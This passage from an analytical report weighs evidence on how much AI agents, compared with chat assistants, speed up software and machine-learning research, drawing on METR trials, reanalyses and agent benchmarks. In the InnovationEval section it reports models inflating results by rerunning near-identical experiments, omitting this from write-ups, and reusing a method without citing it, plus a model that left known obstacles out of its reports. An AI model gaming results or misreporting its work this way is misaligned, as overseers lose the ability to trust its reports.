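The boundary between chat and agent modes was also blurred. Cursor's older chat mode resembled a web chatbot, but the company later merged the two modes into one panel, where the model could search the project, edit files and run commands. Becker and colleagues had trained everyone to use agent mode, but people using it generally generated few tokens and spent little time waiting, much less than if they had left an agent to work for an hour.

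More important, the coin flip decided only whether developers could use AI. They chose between chat and an agent themselves, presumably according to the task. Suppose they used only chat for half the tasks and only an agent for the other half, with equal amounts of work in each. The average 19% increase in completion time could then mean that chat made no difference and agents made tasks take 38% longer, or the reverse. Comparing the tasks by mode wouldn't settle this, because developers may have turned to the agent for tedious work or after chat had failed.

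Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution on some of these projects, but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules. An agent that does most of a task can still save little time if an expert needs almost as long to finish and check the work as to do the whole task.

### The follow-up and its missing developers

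METR started a second experiment in August 2025, after developers had begun adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 participants, 10 from the first study and 47 new ones, supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects (METR, 2026). METR again decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task, but paid them $50 an hour instead of the $150 it had paid in the first study.

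Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. In terms of uplift, the trials compare as follows:

| Trial | AI help tested | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three editor features | 1.27 | Large |
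| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, mainly autocomplete | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mixture, early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | Mixture, late 2025 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR follow-up, new developers | Mixture, late 2025 | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

The new developers' projects included smaller, newer ones, where the first study suggested that AI should help more, so it is a little surprising that these developers gained less than the returning ones. The difference is well within the noise, and the two groups may also have differed in who agreed to take part, so it is weak evidence about small projects. A large speed-up on new code remains a reasonable guess, but METR's experiments have not confirmed it.

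METR calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. An increasing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI. Losing them probably lowers the measured average effect, since they expect to gain the most from AI and some of them will be right.

Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Holding back such tasks removes the largest time savings from the data, even if every developer stays in the study.

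Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, six would take 54 minutes each and four would take 15 minutes each. All ten would take 384 minutes with AI and 600 without, an uplift of 1.56. If she submits only the six that benefit least, the experiment will measure an uplift of 1.11. Random assignment can't fix this because it happens after she has decided what to submit.

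METR also found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the tasks that turn out to be hardest without AI, the tasks they complete will make working without AI look faster than it is. Adjusting for their forecasts helps only if they could tell in advance which tasks would be hard.

When developers run several agents at once, the times they report are unreliable. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that takes it 50 minutes, spends 15 of those minutes instructing it and checking its work, and uses the other 35 to finish another task. If she records 50 minutes for the agent's task and 35 for the other, she reports 85 minutes for 50 minutes of work, which understates the benefit of AI. If she records only the minutes she thinks she spent on each, she may forget some of the checking,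 which would overstate the benefit.

The lower pay probably discouraged some people from taking part too, and METR can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of their attachment to AI. Completion times also don't capture some differences in the work. Some developers said they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, or that the code differed in quality. Some had started choosing different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them.

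METR concludes that the measured speed-up is probably a lower bound for these developers. It believes that AI helped them more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right, because selection of this kind hides large gains. The small measured effect therefore doesn't show how common large gains are. Developers' own reports don't settle this either, since those who report the biggest gains could be overestimating them, as developers in the first study did.

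METR listed several possible changes to the design, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed task. It later tried the fixed task in its pilot comparing two models. It also listed randomizing people instead of tasks, so that each developer would use AI for everything or for nothing. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more reason to refuse to take part.

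### What reanalyses change

Lijo reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's data on the 246 tasks, then tried other methods. The original equation compares typical tasks by averaging the logarithms of their times. Lijo instead estimated the change in total hours, with the same adjustment for forecasts, and found a slowdown of 24%, or an uplift of 0.81 instead of 0.84. This slowdown is larger mainly because times varied more when AI was allowed, so a few very long tasks raised the total. Becker and colleagues' method assumes that the spread of times is the same with and without AI, which would make the two figures equal.

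Lijo also calculated the uncertainty with a method better suited to a study of only 16 developers. The interval for the typical task barely changed, but at 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, it now includes the possibility of no effect. The best estimate for these developers is still a slowdown, but whether it is statistically significant depends on the method.

Lijo finds that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is wide because each task was done only once. Suppose two similar tasks took one and three hours with AI, and two others took two and four hours without it. If the one-hour task would have taken two hours without AI and the three-hour task four, AI helped on both. If they would instead have taken four and two hours, AI helped only on the first. The average times are the same in both cases, so the data fit either one. Even if AI slowed work down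 on average, it may therefore have helped on most tasks and caused long delays on the rest.

METR's first trial was also too small to detect modest effects. Lijo estimates that it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers, which would mean almost 90. The gap between agents and chat could easily be too small for a trial of 16 developers to detect.

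For the follow-up, Lijo finds that the returning developers' total hours fell by 25%, compared with 18% for the typical task. Using total hours raises their estimated uplift from 1.22 to 1.33, but this estimate has the same selection problems, and Lijo draws no further conclusion from it.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of gains that selection might have hidden. Across all developers in the follow-up, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%.

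TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that their gains would have been near the top of those observed. This raised the overall saving to about 20%, an uplift of 1.25. TFD stresses that this estimate is not a true correction, since nobody has data on the missing tasks, and that it deliberately chose assumptions that favored large gains. The assumed gains may still be too low. The task that AI could finish in two hours instead of 20 would have saved 90% of the time, far more than TFD's method can produce from the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

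The reanalyses don't overturn METR's main conclusions, but they make them less precise. The early tools probably slowed these developers by about a fifth, and the later ones probably helped, though the data aren't sufficient to determine by how much.

### What the change can reveal about agents

In the first trial, the 16 developers took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. The 10 who returned for the later trial took 0.82 times as long. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an improvement in the effect of AI of about 1.45 times, with a rough 95% interval of 1.05 to 2.0 if the trials are treated as independent. The improvement was probably real, though the developers who returned may have differed from those who didn't.

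Between the two trials, developers adopted agents and gained practice with AI, and the models also improved. In METR's fixed-task pilot, a better model gave a speed-up of 1.8 times, which is larger than the whole improvement between the two trials. The improvement could therefore have come mostly from the models, mostly from the agents, or from agents that became useful only once the models were good enough.

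The follow-up can't separate these possibilities because it has no chat-only condition. If its estimate of 1.22 is accurate for developers using agents, the advantage of agents over chat still depends on how much the same models would have helped through chat. Agents multiplied output by 1.22 if chat would have given no uplift, but added only 6% if chat would have given 1.15. The true advantage could also be well above 1.22, since selection probably hid some of the largest gains. METR's data are therefore consistent with either a negligible or a large loss from banning agents.

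The developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they valued it, but the condition they refused banned chat and autocomplete as well as agents. People can also value tools that don't make them faster. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had apparently slowed them down, and some found that working with it took less effort. METR could ask developers whether they would do half their work with only chat, and whether they would do half of it without AI, at the same pay. If almost as many refused the chat option, agents would probably be most of what they were unwilling to give up.

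## The same model with and without the ability to act

In the trials with people, the tools, the models and the users' habits mostly changed together. Tests without people can isolate the effect of the tools, because researchers can run the same model on the same tasks twice, once giving a single answer and once working as an agent. But these tests don't directly show how much more a person gets done.

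Acting helps mainly because an agent can try again when a test shows its last attempt failed, and because it doesn't need a person to pass messages between the model and the computer.

### Retrying against a test

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try, the tries are independent, and a reliable test shows which ones worked. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

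1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of success on each try (p = 0.3) and gets five tries (k = 5), its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, even though it hasn't become any better at the task.

The formula overestimates the success rate when errors are correlated, meaning that a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. If the model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 0.3, but five tries solve only about 49% of the tasks. *KernelBench* (2025) tests models on writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do a neural network's calculations on a graphics card. An attempt succeeds if the kernel is correct and runs faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 4% of the middle-level tasks with one attempt and 37% with 100 attempts. It would have reached 98%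 if it had a 4% chance on every task.

Retries work better when the model learns from each failure. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on its first attempt 36% of the time. With ten attempts, it reached 44% if it saw only its previous code, 62% if it also saw error messages and test results, and 72% if it saw timings as well. DeepSeek-V3, however, did better with ten independent attempts (14%) than with ten rounds of full feedback (6%).

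Vague feedback may not help at all. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that had settled on a wrong answer in two tasks. Generic feedback made them rewrite much of the code without improving it, while specific information about the error led to repairs. The researchers chose the tasks partly because of their results, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

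Weak tests can also let wrong answers through. Suppose the test accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones, and the model stops at the first answer that passes. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, it ends with a correct answer 64% of the time instead of 83%, and with a wrong answer that passed 30% of the time. In research, wrong answers that pass may well do more harm than outright failures, because they look finished.

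Agents often write their own tests, which can repeat the mistakes in their code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 agent runs that ended with incorrect code for finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures deform under load. The tests shared an error with the code in 28.5% of these runs and didn't cover enough cases in 73.1%.

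### The person as relay

A chat user can retry too, but she has to pass the code and results between the AI and her computer in every round. As a hypothetical example, a bug might need 15 rounds of running and fixing. Each round takes one minute of machine time, and instructing the AI and reviewing the final result take 15 minutes.

If the person spends 3 minutes relaying each round, the job takes her 15 × 3 + 15 = 60 active minutes and 75 elapsed minutes. With an agent, it takes 15 active minutes and 30 elapsed minutes. The agent's advantage is therefore 4.0 by active time and 2.5 by elapsed time, even though the model makes exactly the same fixes in both cases. Changing the assumptions changes the result a lot:

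| Illustrative case | Chat: active / elapsed minutes | Agent: active / elapsed minutes | Agent's advantage: active / elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds of one machine minute | 60 / 75 | 15 / 30 | 4.0 / 2.5 |
| 5 rounds of one machine minute | 30 / 35 | 15 / 20 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| 15 rounds of one machine hour | 60 / 960 | 15 / 915 | 4.0 / 1.05 |
| 15 rounds of one machine minute, and 15 extra minutes to review the agent's work | 60 / 75 | 30 / 45 | 2.0 / 1.7 |

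Five rounds may be closer to normal for a small, self-contained program. In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026), the three strongest models made a median of 66 to 92 tool calls per session but compiled their code only four to seven times. Many of the other calls presumably opened files or did other things that a chat user wouldn't relay one by one.

Some loops are too long for anyone to relay. In *FastKernels* (2026), Claude Code and two other agents spent a median of 6 to 12 hours on each GPU operation they tried to speed up. A chat user would stop much earlier and accept a slower kernel, or wouldn't start. The relay calculation leaves out this loss because it assumes the person finishes the job.

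The small saving in elapsed time for hour-long rounds, such as training runs, assumes that the person is ready whenever a run ends. An agent can start the next run at two in the morning, so the saving could be much larger in practice.

### Agents and fixed pipelines in 2024

In early comparisons, models resolved far more software issues as agents than when they gave a single answer. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench. For the single answer, a search program picked the files that best matched the issue, and the model wrote a patch from them without running anything. It resolved 1.31% of the issues this way. As an agent that could search, edit and run code, it resolved 12.47%, or 9.5 times as many. Claude 3 Opus improved less, from 3.79% to 10.46%, or 2.8 times as many.

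The design of the tools also mattered. On a subset of 300 issues called SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% when it gave a single answer, 11.00% when it could use an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.00% when it could use commands that Yang and colleagues had designed for language models. The ability to run commands accounted for just over half the gain, and the better-designed commands accounted for the rest.

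A few months later, *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could do as well without choosing its own actions. The program called the model in a fixed sequence. The model narrowed down where the problem was, from files to functions to lines, then wrote 40 candidate patches and a set of tests to reproduce the bug. Ordinary software ran the tests, discarded patches that did badly, and submitted the most common patch among those left.

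With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.00% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70, while SWE-agent resolved 18.33% with the same model at $2.53. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human developers had checked, the figures were 38.8% and 23.2%. A commercial agent using GPT-4o did better than Agentless on Lite, at 38.00%, but the ability to choose actions didn't help a typical agent of that time much.

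Agentless is a borderline case under a restriction to non-agentic AI, because it runs code that the model wrote, but the model never decides what happens next. Xia and colleagues also tried submitting the most common patch without running any tests. This resolved 25.67% of the issues, more than SWE-agent did. Running the project's existing tests raised this to 27.00%, and adding the model's own tests raised it to 32.00%.

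Better tests would have helped more. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 42% of the issues, so Agentless lost ten percentage points by choosing the wrong patch. When Xia and colleagues applied the developers' fix, only 94 of the 213 bug-reproducing tests Agentless had selected correctly showed that the bug was fixed.

### How fixed pipelines compare now

Agents have since scored well above fixed pipelines on the same benchmark, although most of the comparisons also involve better models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that DeepSeek V3 resolved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified with Agentless. Its successor V3.2 resolved 70.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 82.0%. Fixed pipelines are still used, however. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version of Agentless to focus the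 model on writing the repair.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison in machine-learning engineering. It compares a simple agent with MLEvolve, a system in which an outer program prompts a model for code, runs it and decides what to try next. Both had the same models, hardware and time. The agent matched or beat MLEvolve with every leading model tested on both systems. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

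This fits the 2024 results. Outer programs help models that are bad at deciding what to do, and developers have since trained models specifically to use tools. A restriction that allowed fixed pipelines would probably have slowed research only a little in 2024 but would slow it more with current models.

### Newer tests of one model in both forms

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared chat with an agent on tasks from machine-learning competitions. In the chat condition, the model got a description of the task and an overview of the data and had to write a complete script in one reply. If the script crashed, software sent the error message back to the model. In the agent condition, the same model could look through the data, run code and debug it. Both had six hours. The agents did far better, and switching from chat to an agent had the largest effect of any change the researchers tried.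 Adding elaborate search methods or teams of agents made no significant difference.

Other work also suggests that the choice of scaffold matters much less once a model can act. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three agent scaffolds each, and each model's score varied by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points depending on the scaffold. A team would therefore lose about as much from a restriction whether its agent was simple or elaborate.

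The gain from running a model as an agent, rather than asking it for a single answer, depends heavily on the task. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers office work such as formatting documents and building charts. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% as an agent, 32.6 points more than with a single answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, a gain of 16.4 points. The agents could also use software libraries that the single-answer prompt didn't include, so some of the gain came from having more tools rather than from working in a loop.

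The gain was much smaller in *ORCA* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 translated data-science code from one library or language to another. It got 43.33% of 300 tasks right when it answered directly and 49.00% when it worked as an agent. Accuracy rose 14 points on translations from Pandas, a Python library, to the database language PostgreSQL, because running both versions can reveal differences in how they handle missing values or rounding. It rose 2 to 8 points on most other types of translation. Running the code helps less when the output looks right but has, for example, the wrong data type.

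Being able to act helps strong models less. On the finite element tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a 90.6% chance of writing correct code at least once in three attempts when giving single answers, and a 96.5% chance as an agent. Its chance of succeeding all three times rose from 65.9% to 77.1%, so acting made it more consistent, which matters more to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct. Hamdi and colleagues also found cases where agents did worse than single answers.

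On firmware, the software inside small control devices, the ability to act made almost no difference. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five tasks, three times each per condition. The models passed 37 of 105 runs when they couldn't build or test their code and 39 when they could. They passed 56 when they could also resubmit and see detailed results from the hidden tests used for grading. Reliable feedback apparently helped more than the ability to build and test code, as the retry formula would suggest. However, each model had only 15 runs per condition, so the study could reliably detect a difference for any one model only if it was about 45 percentage points or larger.

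A poor scaffold can make a model worse. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.57% at writing missing functions without a scaffold, 39.62% as an agent limited to 10 steps, and 63.51% as an agent limited to 75. The model had been trained specifically for agent work on a different kind of task. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) reports mixed results with a small model that wrote GPU kernels. Prompts that included timing data worked best overall, but only the agent solved tasks that combined several operations. An earlier version of that agent had done worse than a single prompt.

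The results so far compare as follows:

| Task | Model | One answer | Able to act or retry with feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues (SWE-bench) | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3% | 12.5% | 9.52 |
| GPU kernels, middle level | DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 72% | 2.00 |
| Office work | GPT-5.5 | 36.2% | 68.8% | 1.90 |
| Office work | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.6% | 53.0% | 1.45 |
| Code translation | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.3% | 49.0% | 1.13 |
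| Finite element code, best of three | Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 96.5% | 1.07 |
| Firmware | GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 1.08 |
| Firmware | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 53.3% | 0.80 |
| Missing functions, 75 steps | SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 63.5% | 0.95 |

The ratios are small partly because success rates can't exceed 100%, so a score of 90.6% can rise by a factor of at most 1.10. Success rates also don't measure the quality of the successful results. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated rounds of feedback raised the share of correct GPU kernels from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the correct kernels' average speed-up over PyTorch fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times. The kernels that became correct in later rounds were slower than those that were correct from the start. The model has much less information about what to fix when a kernel is slow than when it produces an error message.

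### What a chat user adds

These tests overstate the gap for a person using chat. The model gets only one try in the one-answer condition, but a chat user can run the code and paste back the result for another try, or she may spot the problem and fix it herself. In the retry example, the model succeeds 30% of the time with one try and 83% with five, a ratio of 2.8. If a chat user goes through three tries before giving up, she succeeds 66% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. If she goes through all five, the success rates are equal and the agent's only advantage is the time it saves her.

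A chat user can also give the model the right information. The search program in the 2024 one-answer tests often failed to do this. According to Xia and colleagues, GPT-4's patches covered the right files only 47.3% of the time, and a researcher working in her own code would do much better. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), a model wrote a patch in a single answer for each of 70 issues involving several files. Once it had the code that needed editing, outlines of the surrounding code didn't help it resolve more issues.

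*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found something similar on a task closer to machine-learning research, predicting how language-model training runs would turn out. A single model call had an average error of 0.152. Giving the model data from related runs and the training code reduced the error to 0.101, slightly lower than the 0.111 to 0.118 of agents that looked through files themselves. The test had only about 50 questions, so the small differences between the last three figures don't mean much. On this task, a person who knew which files to attach could have got roughly the agents' result from a chat assistant.

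People also contribute ideas, and they could still do so if AI were restricted to answering questions. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), expert designs helped agents running on three strong models write faster GPU kernels, raising the average speed-up from 1.69 to 2.49 times. A researcher could give the same designs to a chat assistant, but she would then have to pass code and error messages back and forth during debugging.

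Brilliantov and colleagues returned error messages to the model in their chat condition, which made it closer to real chat use than a single answer would be. The agents still did much better. But no person in that test looked at the data, noticed a mislabeled column, or questioned a score that seemed too good. A researcher using chat would do some of this, so her disadvantage relative to an agent should be smaller than the chat model's was.

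The same tests can understate how much time agents save. GPT-5.4's success rate on firmware rose by a factor of only 1.08, but a person using chat would still have to build and test each version herself. In the relay example, chat and the agent both fixed the bug every time, but chat took 4.0 times as much active time.

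## Agents working alone on machine-learning engineering tests

Several benchmarks compare agents with human experts rather than with the same model in a chat window. The agent gets a machine-learning problem, a computer and a budget, and works without help. These tests indicate how much work a researcher could hand over completely.

### Seven tasks under equal conditions

METR published *RE-Bench* in 2024 to test whether agents could do the work of AI research engineers. In each of its seven tasks, the participant, human or AI, starts with an existing solution, a machine with one to six H100s (processors used to train large models), and a way to score progress. Participants can try an idea, check the score and keep whatever helped.

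To compare tasks with different units, the benchmark scores the starting solution as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1. If the starting solution got 20 points and the reference solution 60, a participant who got 50 would score (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A participant who beat the reference solution would score more than 1.

The tasks are hard for people too. According to a summary titled *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts*, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero, meaning they made a measurable improvement, in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

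With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32-hour result combines several eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show what one person would achieve in four days.

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours could be small in absolute terms, because an expert who has spent that time reading the code and setting up experiments may not have improved anything yet. If experts averaged 0.05 and agents 0.20, the agents would score four times as high but cover only a fifth of the distance to the reference solution. The change in scores over time is more informative. Agents found some improvements quickly and then slowed down, while people kept improving their solutions, so a researcher in 2024 could have benefited from giving an agent the first few hours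 of a problem and then taking over.

The human experts may also have had AI help, since the forum post *WeirdML time horizons* notes that METR allowed them to use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. If so, RE-Bench compared an agent working alone with people who could use the chat assistants of the time, which would make it closer to a comparison of agents with chat. But the experts chose whether to use an assistant, and nobody made sure they had the same model as the agent.

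MLE-bench, one of two OpenAI benchmarks that cover related kinds of work, also dates from 2024. It uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model, so an agent's result can be ranked against those of the people who entered. The benchmark is still in use. METR (2026) lists it and RE-Bench as tests that usually pass or fail an agent by comparing its result with what people achieve in a given time, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported such scores for recent models.

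PaperBench, from 2025, asks agents to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers. METR observes that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as on RE-Bench. Reproducing a paper is still not routine for newer models, as the research group Epoch AI found when it recently gave one of them the text of a paper to work from.

### What the same money buys

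RE-Bench compares people and agents by the hour, but an hour of each can cost very different amounts, especially if the agent runs many experiments. METR therefore proposed comparing them by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it would achieve the same improvement as people given the same money. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

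If people achieve a 1% improvement for every c dollars, and an agent with a budget of B dollars achieves an improvement of A(B) percent, then the horizon is the budget B* at which:

A(B*) = B* / c

Suppose people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, while an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more. At $500 the agent is well ahead, since people would have achieved only 0.2%. People catch up at $2,500, which is the agent's horizon even though the agent gained nothing from its last $2,000.

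Running the agent again each time it stalls doesn't get around this. METR explains why by comparing optimization to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon clears them, leaving nothing for a second run to pick, while people can still reach the higher apples. In this model, the agent's advantage depends on how much agents have already picked, but not on how much people have.

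METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes.

To estimate what people's progress cost, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and discussions, then scaled the model's estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. Both methods gave roughly 14 to 16 hours per 1% improvement. METR valued this time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

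METR then had six models work alone, each starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. The agents could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including processor costs. METR rechecked the results and found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in the timings. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

The best agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5% respectively, or roughly one second. People would have needed 16 to 24 hours to do the same. Opus 4.8 gained much more per dollar early on. Its horizon of $3,300 implies that it had gained about 1.3% by the time it had spent that much, so the rest of its budget added only about 0.2%.

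The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR's own check shows:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost is probably above $2,500. One contributor estimated that he also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR didn't count. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of about 23 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. Including this time would roughly double the human cost and make the agents look better.

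The comparison also counts the cost of computing for agents but not for people. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, which METR left out because it was small compared with the cost of their time. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but that cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the horizons much.

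Some of the agents' improvements were good. GPT-5.5 timed the steps of the training run and then rewrote the code that loads the data, which the contest's maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. Others, such as freezing part of the model when it had almost reached the required quality, worked only because they were tuned to the exact target. The maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and thought most of the ideas were not very novel.

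Newer agents would probably do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The computing company Prime Intellect has run these and other models on a related contest to improve the optimizer, the rule that updates a model during training. On the company's scale in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. Fable 5 also kept improving for longer than the older pattern would suggest, with a listed score of 3,010 after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days (lower is better). But these figures don't include what people would have achieved for the same money, so they can't be turned into an expenditure horizon.

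### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers more of the research process than making an existing program faster. It tests whether an agent can come up with a new method, implement it, analyze the results and decide what to try next. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results and conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

In the benchmark, an agent has to match the improvement from a recent paper that its model hasn't seen, and it can use any new method to do so. The first paper was on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one processor) and a strong existing method to beat, and they worked without internet access.

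Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its version also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and excluded gains from outside the rules, only 15% remained. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting good ones. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew repetition would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

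Checking for this reduces the time an agent saves, and the problem may not disappear with better models. OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI also found that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

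Owen and Bye also tested models that probably already had the answer. The SDPO paper was apparently in GPT-6 Astra's training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but dropped it after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the paper's score even when it had the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out the research as well as finding the idea.

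The result is based on a single paper, and the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because researchers usually publish methods that worked. Other people may have spent as much computing on ideas that failed. A typical research team given 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for a new training method might also fail to match SDPO. RE-Bench avoids this problem by including the experts' unsuccessful attempts. InnovationEval is good evidence that these agents can't reliably produce a publishable method alone, but it doesn't measure how far behind an average researcher they are.

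### Longer tasks and weaker yardsticks

METR's most recent results, from November 20, 2026, also show a difference between engineering and judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that publicly available models are getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure.

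METR has updated its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the measure has used RE-Bench's tasks along with a broader set of software tasks and some very short tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has now added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

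Models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. They designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests that reveal something about a model is a large part of some alignment research, so failing at it is more relevant here than a high score for making code faster.

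Progress is getting harder to measure, partly because test sets are running out of tasks that models can't solve. Once a model solves nearly every task in a set, its score no longer measures how much more it could do. Longer tasks fix this, but people have to be timed doing them for comparison. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $24,000, and a reliable average needs several attempts. For some tasks, METR has to estimate the time instead of measuring it.

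*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in these human times matter. METR normally averages only the times of people who succeeded. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful attempts alone suggested.

ErnestScribbler also found that if all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The rate of progress is more certain, because the doubling time stays the same if every horizon is too high by the same factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if the people who did the hardest tasks were more skilled than the others, which would make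 those tasks look too short.

More accurate measurements of how long tasks take people wouldn't solve the problem of which tasks to include. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically graded tests favor clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in their jobs. The new open-ended tasks partly address this, but METR's staff have to judge the results themselves, which is slow and hard for others to check.

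### A 52-fold speed-up and a 15% score

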